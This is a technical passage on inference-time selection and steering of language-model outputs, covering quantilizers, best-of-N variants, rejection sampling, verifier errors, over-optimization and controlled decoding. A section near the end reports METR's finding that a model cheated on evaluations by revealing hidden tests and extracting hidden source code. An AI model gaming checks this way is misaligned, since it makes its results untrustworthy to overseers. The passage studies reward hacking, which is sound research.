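A quantilizer fixes the fraction instead of the threshold. It returns a random answer from the top fraction f of the base model's answers, ranked by score. If an answer straddles the cut-off, only part of its probability counts. With f = 0.1 in the four-answer example, the top tenth consists of D's entire probability of 0.01 and 0.09 from C, so the quantilizer returns D 10% of the time and C 90%. It never multiplies an answer's probability by more than 1/f.

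Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilizers in 2015 for cases where the score leaves out something that people care about. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a system with the task of winning money on the stock market and no regard for whether it causes a crash. Let c(y) ≥ 0 be the harm that the score ignores. Since p(y) ≤ p0(y)/f,

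(average of c over outputs of p) ≤ (1/f) · (average of c over outputs of p0).

With f = 0.01, the expected harm is at most 100 times that of the base model, whatever the harm is. This bound is useful only if the base model's expected harm is very small.

If all one knows about the harm is its average under the base model, no other method gets a higher average score than quantilization for the same worst-case guarantee. *when to use quantilization* credits V. Kosoy with an argument for this. In the worst case, all the harm lies in the answers whose probability has grown by the largest factor, so the expected harm grows by that factor too. For a given limit on that factor, a quantilizer gets the highest average score by raising the probability of the highest-scoring answers to the limit and dropping the rest.

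A decoding program cannot rank every answer the base model could give, but it can draw n answers, keep the k with the highest scores and return one of those at random. Each of the n draws then has at most a 1/k chance of being the output, so no answer becomes more than n/k times as likely as it was under the base model. Choosing from the top 10 of 1,000 has the same limit as best-of-100 and takes ten times as many draws, but the result is closer to a true quantilizer and has a higher average rank.

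### Soft best-of-N

Best-of-N approximates the tilted distribution for some β, but N is a coarse control, and drawing more answers always strengthens selection. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) uses β to set the strength of selection separately from N. The program draws N answers and picks one at random with probability proportional to exp(score/β). As β approaches zero, this becomes ordinary best-of-N, and for very large β it is close to drawing a single answer from the base model. With β fixed, the output distribution approaches the tilted distribution as N grows.

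The paper's bound on the remaining distance depends on how unevenly the weights exp(score/β) vary over base-model answers, measured by their variance divided by the square of their mean. This quantity is the coverage coefficient C of the tilted distribution minus one. In the notation used here,

KL(p\* ‖ p) ≤ log( 1 + (C − 1)/N ).

This is the divergence from the tilted distribution p\* to the sampler's distribution p. In the four-answer example, C is about 2.0 at β = 1, so 100 draws bring the divergence to 0.01 nats or less. At β = 0.5, C is about 7.5, and the same guarantee requires 650 draws.

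When C is unknown but the scores lie between 0 and 1, the bound becomes sinh²(1/(2β))/N. Bringing it down to 0.01 nats takes 28 draws at β = 1, about 3,700 at β = 0.2 and about 550,000 at β = 0.1. Strong selection takes many draws because a small β puts most of the probability on the highest-scoring answers, and the program can't return an answer it hasn't drawn.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* also claims that no rate faster than 1/N is possible in general, and illustrates this with a two-answer case. Direct calculation does not support this. For a fair coin with scores 0 and 1 and β = 1, the divergence is 0.0066 nats at N = 4 and 0.0015 at N = 8, so doubling N reduces it more than fourfold. The 1/N bound is still valid, but far fewer draws may be needed than it suggests.

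Soft best-of-N also keeps the limit of N on any answer, since it too returns one of N base-model draws.

### Rejection sampling

Rejection sampling reproduces a target distribution exactly, but the number of draws is not fixed in advance. Let R be the largest ratio of target to base probability over all answers. The program draws y from the base model and accepts it with probability p\*(y)/(R · p0(y)), which is never above one. If it rejects y, it draws again. The chance that a given draw is y and the program accepts it is

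p0(y) · p\*(y)/(R · p0(y)) = p\*(y)/R.

Accepted answers therefore follow p\* exactly. The overall acceptance rate is 1/R, so the expected number of draws is R. The max divergence is the logarithm of R, so capping it at 5 nats also caps the expected number of draws at about 148.

For a tilted distribution, the acceptance probability simplifies to exp((score − highest score)/β), so the program needs to know the highest possible score but not the normalising sum Z. At β = 1 in the four-answer example, it accepts A 5% of the time, B 14%, C 37% and D always, and needs 6.9 draws on average. If the developer sets the highest score one point too high to be safe, the answers still follow p\*, but the number of draws grows by a factor of exp(1/β), which is about 22,000 at β = 0.1.

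Longer answers require far more draws. If every token of a 100-token answer has to be twice as likely under the target as under the base model, the ratio for the whole answer is 2^100, and rejection sampling needs about 10^30 draws. Best-of-N cannot match the target with any practical N either.

*Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* studies this problem in a simplified model where tokens are independent and an answer's score is the average of its tokens' scores. For example, if each token is equally likely to be good or bad, a 100-token answer has 50 good tokens on average, and the best of 16 answers has about 59. Drawing 16 candidates for each token and keeping the best would make nearly all 100 tokens good while generating the same 1,600 tokens in total. However, it would also increase the divergence from the base model much more, to about 69 nats, and would require a verifier that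 can score individual tokens during generation.

### Learned baselines

*Learnable Chernoff Baselines for Provable Inference-Time Alignment* (Madhow, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reduces the computation needed for rejection sampling in models that build an output in steps. Its experiments use diffusion models, which start from noise or fully masked text and repeatedly refine the whole output. At each step, the exact method proposes a next state and accepts it with probability exp(v − B), where v is the estimated logarithm of the value function and B is a fixed ceiling on v. If every likely next state has a v far below B, the method rejects nearly every proposal. With scores between −1 and 1 and a β of 0.1, the only general guarantee is that it needs an average of at most e^20, or nearly 500 million, proposals per step.

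A learned Chernoff baseline replaces B with a ceiling that depends on the current state. Where all the options are poor, the ceiling is low and the program soon accepts one of them. This introduces a small error. In at most a fraction δ of cases, the value exceeds the learned ceiling, and because an acceptance probability cannot go above one, the program accepts the best states somewhat too rarely. Madhow and colleagues prove a bound on the resulting total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event.

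The first test of the method used a two-dimensional mixture of normal distributions in which about one base-model sample in a thousand received the reward. The learned baselines matched rejection sampling with 5.5 times the computation of an unguided sample, while rejection sampling needed 69 times. Best-of-N needed about seven times as many queries as the learned baselines for a similar result.

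The second test used LLaDA-8B, a diffusion language model with 8 billion parameters. It had to write a three-sentence story whose sentences began with A, B and C, and earned a third of a point for each correct letter:

| Method | Average score | Computation relative to one answer |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.77 | 1.00 |
| Best-of-2 | 0.89 | 2.00 |
| Rejection sampling, β = 0.1 | 0.92 | 12.60 |
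| Learned baselines, β = 0.1 | 0.92 | 1.59 |

Madhow and colleagues report 20–40% fewer queries than best-of-N at a similar score, a much smaller reduction than over rejection sampling. These figures don't include the one-time training of the value estimate and the baselines. The LLaDA results in the table also used δ = 0.5, where the bound on the total variation distance exceeds one and so provides no guarantee. The close match with rejection sampling is therefore an experimental result for this prompt.

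### Stopping weak answers early

Best-of-N uses most of its computation on answers that it then discards. If the verifier can roughly score unfinished answers, the program can stop the weak ones early. For example, it could write the first 50 tokens of 1,000 answers, keep the best 100 and finish those. For 500-token answers, this takes 95,000 tokens instead of 500,000, and 1,100 verifier calls instead of 1,000. However, the program may discard the answer that would have scored highest when finished, because its first 50 tokens scored poorly.

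Sun and colleagues studied this danger by scoring 1,000 answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct to a single prompt, first after 256 tokens and again at the end. The two scores correlated substantially. The best cut-off would have saved 85.5% of the tokens without losing the highest-scoring answer, but it can be identified only once the final scores are known.

Speculative rejection is a practical method that starts more answers than the GPU could finish, up to about 5,000. Each time GPU memory is nearly full, a reward model scores the unfinished answers and the program drops a fixed fraction with the lowest scores, for example the lower half. With the Llama-3-8B base model on prompts from AlpacaFarm, a set of user instructions, the method reached scores on one GPU that best-of-N needed 16 to 32 GPUs to reach. The gain was smaller for the instruction-tuned version, which writes shorter answers and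 so gives the program fewer chances to drop any.

Sun and colleagues also had GPT-4-Turbo compare answers from speculative rejection and from best-of-3,840 with those from best-of-120. Averaged over three models, speculative rejection won 66% of the time and best-of-3,840 won 63%. The results varied widely by model. Speculative rejection had the higher win rate on Llama-3-8B, 74% to 59%, but the lower one on Mistral-7B, 69% to 76%. Part of the measured speed-up may come from the software, because speculative rejection ran on a purpose-built inference system and best-of-N on a standard library function.

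Early stopping saves computation but does not tighten the guarantee on rare outcomes. The returned answer is still one of those the program started, so the number started limits how much more likely any answer can become. If the program starts 5,000 answers, an answer can become up to 5,000 times as likely, even if it finishes only a few of them.

In *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025) apply the same idea to beam search, which extends several partial solutions at once and keeps the best after each reasoning step. A process verifier scores each step after its first 32, 64 or 128 tokens, and the program finishes only the steps with the best early scores. The correlation between early scores and finished-step scores was above 0.78 at 32 tokens and above 0.9 at 64. On three mathematics benchmarks, with models of 3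 billion parameters, the method reduced computation by a factor of 1.4 to 9 at about the same accuracy.

Cheshmi and colleagues also show that the chance of dropping the best of N candidates is at most (N − 1) · exp(−Δ²/(4σ²)), where Δ is the smallest gap in expected early score between the best candidate and any other, and σ is the size of the noise. With 64 candidates, Δ must be about six times σ to bring this bound below 1%. Two good candidates will often be closer than that, so the experiments are better evidence for the method than the bound.

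Starting fewer answers can save more computation than cutting answers short. *Funnel of Thoughts* (2026) compares the two approaches for majority voting, where the program returns the most common of 32 final answers and needs no verifier. Pruning unfinished solutions saved 28.8% of the computation overall and 44.0% on hard problems, which have longer unproductive stretches. Starting no more answers once the votes agreed saved 69.4% at equal accuracy. It saved less on hard problems, where agreement takes longer. Using both methods saved 80.9% and lowered accuracy by 0.4 percentage points.

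## Selecting with a flawed score

Drawing more answers does not make a pass/fail checker more reliable. Suppose a base model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, and the checker accepts every right answer but also 2% of the wrong ones. Out of 1,000 draws, about 100 are right and pass, along with about 18 of the 900 wrong ones. An answer that passes therefore has a 100/118, or 85%, chance of being right, whether it came on the first draw or the hundredth. If the base model is right only 1% of the time, about 10 right and 20 wrong answers pass, and the chance falls to about 34%.

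A divergence budget doesn't separate right passing answers from wrong ones either, because conditioning on a pass makes both more likely by the same factor, about 34 in the harder case. A better checker does help, and adding a second one with the same error rates and independent mistakes would raise the share of passing answers that are right from 34% to 96%. But two test suites for the same program will probably miss some of the same bugs.

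### Checkers that pass wrong answers

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming problems. They used the unit tests that come with each problem as the checker, and much more thorough hidden tests to decide whether a program was correct. They drew at least 200 programs per problem from each model on HumanEval, and 50 on MBPP. Among programs that passed the unit tests, those from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. For many of the weaker models, even unlimited draws would not have matched the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o.

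The arithmetic above is enough to produce this pattern. Even if a checker passes 2% of wrong answers from every model, false positives make up a larger share of the weaker model's passing answers, because it gives fewer right answers. Stroebl and colleagues offer a different explanation, speculating that weaker models understand the problems less well and write fragile code, which may also be true.

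They also read ten of the false positives. One problem was to return only the positive numbers in a list, but the program also converted decimals to integers. It passed because the original tests contained only integers. Other programs failed on an empty list or were too slow on large inputs.

For a single question the ceiling is fixed, but over a set of questions the share of returned answers that are wrong can grow with the number of draws allowed. Suppose the base model gets half the questions right 90% of the time and the other half 1% of the time, with the same checker as before. With one draw per question, nearly all the answers that pass are to easy questions, and only 2% of the returned answers are wrong. With unlimited draws, the program also returns an answer to every hard question, and two-thirds of those are wrong, which raises the overall share of wrong answers to 33%.

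Whether the extra answers are worth having depends on how much harm a wrong one does. If a wrong answer does four times as much harm as a right one does good, an answer is worth returning only if it is right more than 80% of the time. The question with 85% meets this threshold, but the one with 34% does not. Stroebl and colleagues computed the best number of draws for several ratios of harm to benefit, ignoring the compute used. At a ratio of four, the best number was five or fewer for all four of the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted. False positives rose steeply with more draws for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but only gradually for the Code Llama models, for which many more draws were worthwhile when the ratio was low. They could not explain the difference.

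These experiments used models from 2024 and tests written by people. If a model writes its own tests, the checker may also reject correct answers. A proof checker works much better because it accepts no invalid proofs, so the program can keep drawing samples until one passes.

### Why more draws help and then hurt

With graded scores, drawing more answers can make the selected answer worse. This is called over-optimization, where the proxy score keeps rising under stronger selection while the true score falls. Huang and colleagues analyse when this happens with best-of-N.

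They assume that both scores lie between 0 and R. The verifier's error ε is the root-mean-square difference between proxy and true score over the base model's outputs. They compare best-of-N with any better distribution that one might hope to match, and let C be that distribution's coverage coefficient. The regret is the amount by which best-of-N falls short of it in average true score. Leaving out constants and a logarithm, their bound is

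regret ≤ R · C/N + ε · √N.

The term R · C/N accounts for good answers that the N draws miss. On average, the better distribution makes its outputs C times as likely as the base model does, so at most a fraction C/M of them can be more than M times as likely. N draws can roughly reproduce the outputs for which this ratio is somewhat below N, but they miss the rest.

The term ε · √N covers verifier errors. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, used earlier for rare outcomes,

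(average error over outputs of p) ≤ √(coverage coefficient of p) · ε.

For best-of-N, the coverage coefficient is at most N. A verifier can have a small error on typical outputs and a large one on answers that the base model rarely gives. If the error raises the scores of those rare answers, a large N makes selecting one of them more likely.

Take R = 1, a coverage coefficient of 10 and an error of 0.01:

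| N | Missed good answers | Verifier errors | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 1.03 |
| 30 | 0.33 | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 160 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The sum is lowest near N = 160 and changes little between 100 and 250. The table leaves out the constants, so it shows only how the two terms trade off, not the regret on any real prompt. A developer would also have trouble finding the best N, because C and ε differ from prompt to prompt.

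Huang and colleagues prove that best-of-N itself causes the problem, not a loose bound. For large N, they construct cases in which the regret is at least about ε · √N, even though good answers are easy to find. They also show that for every N, the regret is at least about ε^(2/3) in some cases. For C of 16 or more, no method can guarantee a regret below a quarter of √C · ε. So if the verifier's error fell by a factor of 1,000, the best guarantee for best-of-N would improve by a factor of only 100, while the limit for all methods would improve by a factor of 1,000. These bounds describe worst cases.

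Best-of-N does much better if the target distribution never multiplies an answer's probability under the base model by more than some moderate factor. An N slightly above that factor then comes close to the best possible guarantee. Many benchmarks meet this condition. If answers are simply right or wrong, the ideal distribution is the base model conditional on being right, which multiplies every right answer's probability by the same factor.

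### A sampler with a chi-squared penalty

InferenceTimePessimism is the alternative that Huang and colleagues propose. It uses the objective J from earlier with half the chi-squared divergence in place of KL. The best distribution is then

p(y) = p0(y) · max(0, (r(y) − λ)/β),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. The weight grows in a straight line with the score, whereas the weight in a tilted distribution grows exponentially.

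In the four-answer example with β = 0.5, λ is 0.42. The sampler never returns A, and it multiplies the probabilities of B, C and D by 1.16, 3.16 and 5.16, which gives an average score of 1.70. A tilted distribution with the same average score multiplies the probability of D by nearly 12. The base model gives D only 1% of the time, so D's score can be further off than the other answers' scores without making the average error large. The "pessimism" in the name refers to this caution about rare answers with high scores.

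The program draws N answers and uses their scores to estimate λ. It then runs rejection sampling with the resulting weights. If it accepts none of N answers, it returns one more draw from the base model.

The straight-line weight also reduces the number of draws needed for sampling. The average number of draws is set by the largest ratio of target to base probability, which is at most about R/β with the chi-squared penalty but can approach exp(R/β) with a KL penalty. For R = 1, this means about 11 draws compared with up to 22,000 at β = 0.1, and about 21 compared with up to 485 million at β = 0.05. The same β doesn't give equally strong selection under the two penalties, so these figures overstate the reduction in draws for a given improvement in score.

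Again without constants or logarithms, the regret is at most

√C · ε + β · C + ε²/β.

Choosing β = ε/√C makes all three terms equal to √C · ε, which is about 0.03 in the numerical example. Their sum is 0.095, half of the 0.19 for best-of-N, and reaching it takes roughly 320 draws. With a verifier ten times as accurate, the sum would be 0.0095, compared with 0.041 for best-of-N, so the relative advantage grows as the verifier improves. For any fixed β, the guarantee also holds for every sufficiently large N, so a developer can draw more samples without weakening it. Choosing a good β still requires some idea of C and ε.

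Huang and colleagues tested both methods with Phi-3-Mini as the base model, on primary-school mathematics (GSM8K), multiple-choice mathematics and chemistry questions (MMLU) and competition mathematics (MATH). Best-of-N used N = 8,192. The entries are the increase in accuracy over the base model, in per cent.

| Verifier | GSM8K, best-of-N | GSM8K, chi-squared | MMLU, best-of-N | MMLU, chi-squared | MATH, best-of-N | MATH, chi-squared |
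|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6 | 0.9 | −5.6 | −0.7 | 3.3 | 3.4 |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | 4.1 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 14.3 | 15.4 | 18.4 |
| Llama-RM (3B) | 12.1 | 12.0 | 25.4 | 24.5 | 41.7 | 41.5 |
| Armo-RM (7B) | 13.1 | 12.4 | 16.2 | 21.1 | 21.7 | 26.7 |

The clearest difference is on GSM8K with the smallest verifier, where best-of-N with 8,192 draws scored below the unsteered base model. The error margins are about one point for GSM8K and four to six points for the other two benchmarks, so most of the remaining differences could be chance. The comparison also favours the new sampler, because the table uses the best β for each case but the same very large N for every best-of-N result. Huang and colleagues suspect that the gaps are small because all three benchmarks grade answers as right or wrong, and their theory predicts that a well-chosen N is nearly optimal under such grading.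 They expect larger gaps on tasks such as grading whole proofs.

### Heavy-tailed errors

If scores are bounded between 0 and R, one error can do only limited harm. Many reward models are unbounded, and Kwa and colleagues ask what a KL budget guarantees for them. They write the proxy score as the true score plus an error, and call a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential in t.

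If a proxy score is heavy-tailed, a steered distribution can provably reach any average proxy score with a KL divergence arbitrarily close to zero. The resulting failure is called catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it.

The construction takes the answers with scores above t and raises their total probability to c/t. They then add at least c to the average score, however large t is. Suppose the chance of an error above t is 1/t³, and c is 10:

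- With t = 1,000, answers that appear once in a billion outputs must appear 1% of the time. This takes 0.15 nats.
- With t = 1,000,000, answers with a base probability of 10^−18 must appear once in 100,000 outputs. This takes only 0.0003 nats.

The average proxy score rises by at least 10 points in both cases. If scores instead followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a 10-point rise would take 50 nats of KL divergence.

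If the true score is light-tailed, it hardly changes, because its possible gain shrinks to zero along with the KL divergence. For a normally distributed true score with a standard deviation of 1, a KL divergence of at most 0.0003 nats allows an average gain of at most about 0.024. This part of the argument needs no assumption about how errors and true scores are related.

Kwa and colleagues have shown only that such distributions exist, and a given steering method may not find one. They think methods that cap the KL divergence, or adjust β to hold it at a target, would likely end up with little true gain. With heavy tails, the tilted distribution doesn't exist in the idealised case, because its normalising sum Z is infinite for every β. A real model has a finite number of answers, so Z is finite, but the most extreme errors could still dominate it.

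Selection by threshold fails in a similar way. Suppose the program draws answers until one scores at least t, and the error is independent of the true score and has a sufficiently heavier tail than it. Kwa and colleagues prove, under slightly stronger conditions on the tails, that the average true score of the returned answers approaches the base model's average as t rises. With the error above and a normally distributed true score, an answer that scores 1,000 almost certainly does so because of error alone.

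A cap on the max divergence prevents part of this, because if no answer becomes more than N times as likely, the average size of the error can grow at most N-fold. In the example with t = 1,000,000, the steered model multiplies some probabilities by 10^13, far more than best-of-N could. The cap keeps the error finite but doesn't ensure that the true score improves.

The light-tailed case is much more favourable. If the error and the true score are independent and both light-tailed, and the true score has no upper limit, then the average true score of the tilted distribution grows without limit as β approaches zero. Independence is a demanding condition, and an apparently mild weakening of it is enough to break the analogous result for thresholds. In a counterexample from Kwa and colleagues, true scores follow a standard normal distribution, and the verifier is exact except on answers with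 true scores between −1 and 1, where it adds normal noise with a variance of 4. The noise averages zero at every true score. Yet very high proxy scores come almost entirely from the noisy middle, so the average true score stays finite however high the threshold goes. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit at 0. Direct calculation gives 1, since answers near the top of the noisy range need the least luck.)

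Kwa and colleagues then looked for heavy tails in two real reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts from a Llama chat model were close to normally distributed. On strings of random tokens, the smaller model's scores also looked normal and Starling's were ambiguous. Because sampling rarely reaches the extreme tail, they also used a technique developed for jailbreaks to search for token sequences that Starling scores highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with the base model's average of 0.33. Producing it 1% of the time would add only about 0.02 to the average score and require the 13.35 nats of divergence mentioned earlier, whereas heavy tails would allow a large gain with little divergence.

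So catastrophic Goodhart probably doesn't limit reward models of this kind. The evidence is incomplete, since the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible sequences and light-tailed scores only suggest light-tailed errors. Light tails also don't prevent ordinary over-optimization. Leo Gao and co-authors had already observed it in small reward models, and Kwa and colleagues think it happens because errors and true scores are not independent. The features that earn an answer an undeserved score may also make the answer worse.

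Capping the score would prevent the catastrophic case, but it can introduce another error. A trading system with capped rewards, for example, would score a large loss and a ruinous one the same.

### Finding the peak

If the true score rises and then falls with N, a developer needs to know where to stop. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, estimate this point from a sample of answers that have both proxy and true scores. They replace each proxy score by its rank u among base-model answers. The average true score for any N is then an average over the sample, weighted by the factor N · u^(N−1) from earlier. Its derivative with respect to N is zero when

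∫ (true score at rank u) · (1 + N · log u) · u^(N−1) du = 0.

Their program, HedgeTune, solves this equation numerically, with similar equations for the other methods.

Suppose the true score equals the verifier's percentile rank up to the 95th percentile, then falls linearly to zero at the very top. The base model's average true score is 0.48. Best-of-N sampling raises this to a peak of 0.72 at N = 6, but the average falls to 0.63 at N = 16 and 0.19 at N = 100, even though the average proxy rank keeps rising. The verifier scores the bottom 95% of answers correctly, but its errors on the top 5% make selection worse than sampling from the base model well before N = 100.

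Khalaf and colleagues claim that, for any bounded true score, the average true score can have at most one peak or trough as selection gets stronger. This claim is too general. Suppose the true score is 1 for ranks between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles and above the 99.999th, and 0 elsewhere. A single sample then averages 0.10, best-of-50 averages 0.95, best-of-5,000 averages 0.06, and best-of-1,000,000 averages nearly 1, so the average has both a peak and a trough. The claim holds if the true score itself rises and then falls with the proxy rank, as in the previous example. In other cases, the equation may have several solutions, and a developer should plot the whole curve.

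They also propose best-of-Poisson, which draws one answer plus a Poisson-distributed number of additional answers with mean μ, and returns the highest-scoring one. When scores are evenly spread, as ranks are, the result is almost identical to a tilted distribution, with a KL divergence at most 0.007 nats higher at the same average score. Since the average number of draws is μ + 1, no answer becomes more than μ + 1 times as likely as in a single draw. The strength of selection depends only on μ, whereas soft best-of-N needs both N and β.

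In a synthetic test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, Khalaf and colleagues made the true score fall as the proxy score rose within the top few per cent of answers. When this affected the top 5%, soft best-of-N with a tuned β had a true score about 10% higher than ordinary best-of-N from N of about 50 onwards. A more realistic test used the AlpacaFarm instructions, with a large reward model supplying the true score. They trained verifiers with 44 million parameters on that model's preferences, and in some runs a quarter of the labels were wrong. Where over-optimization appeared, tuning kept each method at or near its peak true score. With some verifiers the true score fell from the start, and the best setting was to use the base model unchanged.

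HedgeTune needs true scores only for a one-time calibration, and an expensive model acting as judge could provide them. The calibration is then only as good as the judge's scores, and it may not carry over to prompts unlike those in the calibration sample.

Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026), in *Best-of-Tails*, avoid the need for true scores by adjusting selection to each prompt's proxy scores. They weight each of N draws by

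[1 + (α − 1) · r/β]^(1/(α − 1)),

with scores r between 0 and 1. As α approaches 1, this becomes the exponential weight of a tilted distribution. At α = 2, it is a straight line, like the weight under a chi-squared penalty. At β = 0.1, an answer with a score of 1 gets 148 times the weight of one with a score of 0.5 when α is close to 1. At α = 1.5 it gets 2.9 times the weight, and at α = 2 only 1.8 times.

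To choose α, the program measures how crowded the scores are near the maximum. It uses the Hill estimator, a standard tool for the tails of distributions, on roughly the top √N scores. The estimate κ is large if many answers score close to the maximum. For example, κ = 1 means that half of all answers score above 0.5, and κ = 0.1 means that only one in a thousand does. Then

α = 1 + κ/(κ + κ0),

where κ0 is a constant for the whole set of prompts. Hsu and colleagues call a large κ a heavy tail, which is almost the reverse of the usage in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, where a heavy tail means rare scores of enormous size. Their reasoning is that if high scores are rare, the program must select strongly to benefit from them. If high scores are common, strong selection gains little and mostly picks out errors.

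The Best-of-Tails paper compares the methods on GSM8K, MMLU, MATH and AlpacaFarm with up to 1,024 draws. As N grew, true scores eventually fell for best-of-N and soft best-of-N, and levelled off early for the chi-squared method. Best-of-Tails reached higher true scores than the chi-squared method and did not decline later. The early levelling off may partly reflect how the paper writes the chi-squared weight. Huang and colleagues subtract a term λ, which allows the weight of a weaker answer to fall to zero. The paper's version omits λ, so an answer with a score of 1 can never get more than twice the weight of one with a score of 0.5, however small β is.

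Best-of-Tails still requires the developer to know the highest possible score and to set β, κ0 and the number of top scores to use. Hsu and colleagues set κ0 to the median κ across prompts, which requires no true scores, but they say that κ0 and the number of top scores need validation. They also warn that κ is noisy with fewer than 50 draws and can be misleading when the scores form several clusters. More fundamentally, the shape of the proxy scores doesn't show whether they are correct, so Best-of-Tails treats a few bad answers that the verifier scores highly the same way as a few excellent ones.

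### Models that exploit the checker

In the examples so far, the base model ran into the verifier's errors by chance, but a capable model can also look for them. In June 2026, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. It counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

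The detected rate of cheating was higher than for any public model METR had tested with the same agent software, and the measured horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored it:

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon (hours) | 95% interval (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Failure | 11.3 | 5 to 40 |
| Left out | 71 | 13 to 11,400 |
| Success | Over 270 | Not given |

METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR also believes that the wording of the tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats, so a checker's false-positive rate can depend on that wording as well as on the checker.

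METR was only measuring the model, but a decoding program that resamples until the tests pass would encounter the same cheating. If a model solved a task honestly in 10% of attempts and passed the tests by cheating in another 5%, a third of the solutions the program returned would be cheats.

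## Guiding each token with a verifier of partial answers

Rejection sampling needed about 10^30 whole answers in the earlier example, where each of 100 tokens had to become twice as likely. A program that can score unfinished answers needs far fewer, because it can guide the choice of every token. With an exact value function, it samples from the tilted distribution without discarding anything. But learned value functions contain errors, and small errors can add up over a long answer. We assume for now that the scores of finished answers are correct, so errors can only come from scoring unfinished ones.

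### The exact next-token rule

Let w(y) be the weight of a finished answer y, either exp(r(y)/β) or the 1 or 0 that a pass/fail verifier assigns. The value function V of a partial answer is the average of w over the base model's completions of it. For an empty partial answer, V equals the normalising sum Z.

The tilted distribution gives each answer a probability of p0(y) · w(y)/Z. Adding this up over all answers with the same first t tokens gives the probability of that beginning:

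p\*(y1 … yt) = p0(y1 … yt) · V(y1 … yt) / Z

Dividing by the same expression for t − 1 tokens gives the next-token rule:

p\*(yt | y1 … yt−1) = p0(yt | y1 … yt−1) · V(y1 … yt) / V(y1 … yt−1)

The denominator is the same for every candidate token, so the program multiplies each token's base probability by the value of the partial answer that the token would create, then rescales the products to sum to one.

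For example, suppose 90% of the base model's answers start with A, and 1% of those end validly. The other 10% start with B, and 90% of those end validly. The products are 0.9 · 0.01 = 0.009 for A and 0.1 · 0.9 = 0.09 for B, so the program should choose A only about 9% of the time.

### Controlled decoding

Computing V exactly would usually require going through every possible completion, so developers train a network to estimate it. *Controlled Decoding from Language Models* (Mudgal, Lee and colleagues, 2023) calls this network a prefix scorer. The paper's prefix scorer estimates the expected score of the finished answer rather than its expected weight. Each token's base probability is then multiplied by exp(λ · expected score), where λ plays the role of 1/β.

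Mudgal and colleagues prove that this rule is optimal for an objective that considers one token at a time and assumes that the base model writes the rest. The rule doesn't give the tilted distribution over whole answers. Suppose one token always leads to a score of 1, while another leads to a score of 3 a tenth of the time and to 0 otherwise. At β = 0.5, the rule uses the expected scores of 1 and 0.3, which favour the safe token by a factor of exp(1.4), or about 4. The exact rule uses exp(2) = 7.4 for the safe token and 0.1 · exp(6) + 0.9 = 41.2 for the risky one, which favour the risky token by a factor of 5.6. It accounts for the steering of later tokens, which raises the chance of a 3 after the risky token from 10% to 98%.

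The paper compares two ways to train the prefix scorer. CD-FUDGE, which follows Yang and Klein's method, draws answers from the base model and labels every prefix of an answer with the full answer's score. These labels are noisy because a good prefix gets a low label if the answer finishes badly. CD-Q instead trains the scorer's estimate for each prefix to match its average estimate one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. It uses the real score only for complete answers. CD-Q can learn from answers the base model did not generate, but it needs the base model's next-token probabilities during training.

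The program can use the scorer token by token or in blocks. Token-wise control runs the scorer at every token, which roughly doubles the computation if the scorer is as large as the base model. Block-wise control draws K continuations of M tokens, keeps the one with the highest estimate and repeats. Like best-of-K, this generates K times as many tokens as an unguided answer, but a user sees the first text after M tokens instead of after K whole answers.

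Mudgal and colleagues tested the methods with small PaLM 2 models. When the score was the length of the reply, block-wise CD-Q with K = 6 gave about the same length and estimated KL as best-of-50. When the goal was helpful and harmless replies, token-wise control made little difference. Block-wise control helped substantially but fell short of best-of-K, as it did on summaries of Reddit posts. One likely reason is that the scorers picked the human-preferred reply in a pair 63% of the time, compared with 71% for the reward model that best-of-K used. Smaller blocks generally gave a worse trade-off between quality and divergence.

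A prefix scorer trained for one base model also worked with larger PaLM 2 models without retraining, performing about as well as best-of-K. It could also be combined with fine-tuning. At a total KL of about 5 nats, selecting among 8 continuations per block from a fine-tuned model did about as well as selecting among 32 from the original model.

But selecting in blocks weakens the guarantee on rare outcomes, because each block is a separate round of best-of-K and the limits on divergence add up. A 500-token answer in blocks of 32 tokens has 16 blocks, so with K = 6 the limits are 28.7 nats for the max divergence and 15.3 nats for the KL. For best-of-50, they are 3.9 and 2.9 nats. Best-of-50 can make a one-in-a-million outcome at most 50 times as likely, whereas the limits for block-wise selection don't rule out the outcome happening every time.

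### Masking forbidden tokens

When the requirement is a formal rule, such as a grammar, many systems skip the value function and use constrained decoding, or masking. At each step, a checker finds the tokens that rule out a valid ending, and the program sets their probabilities to zero and rescales the rest. Every finished answer is then valid, but masking accounts only for whether a valid ending exists, not how likely one is.

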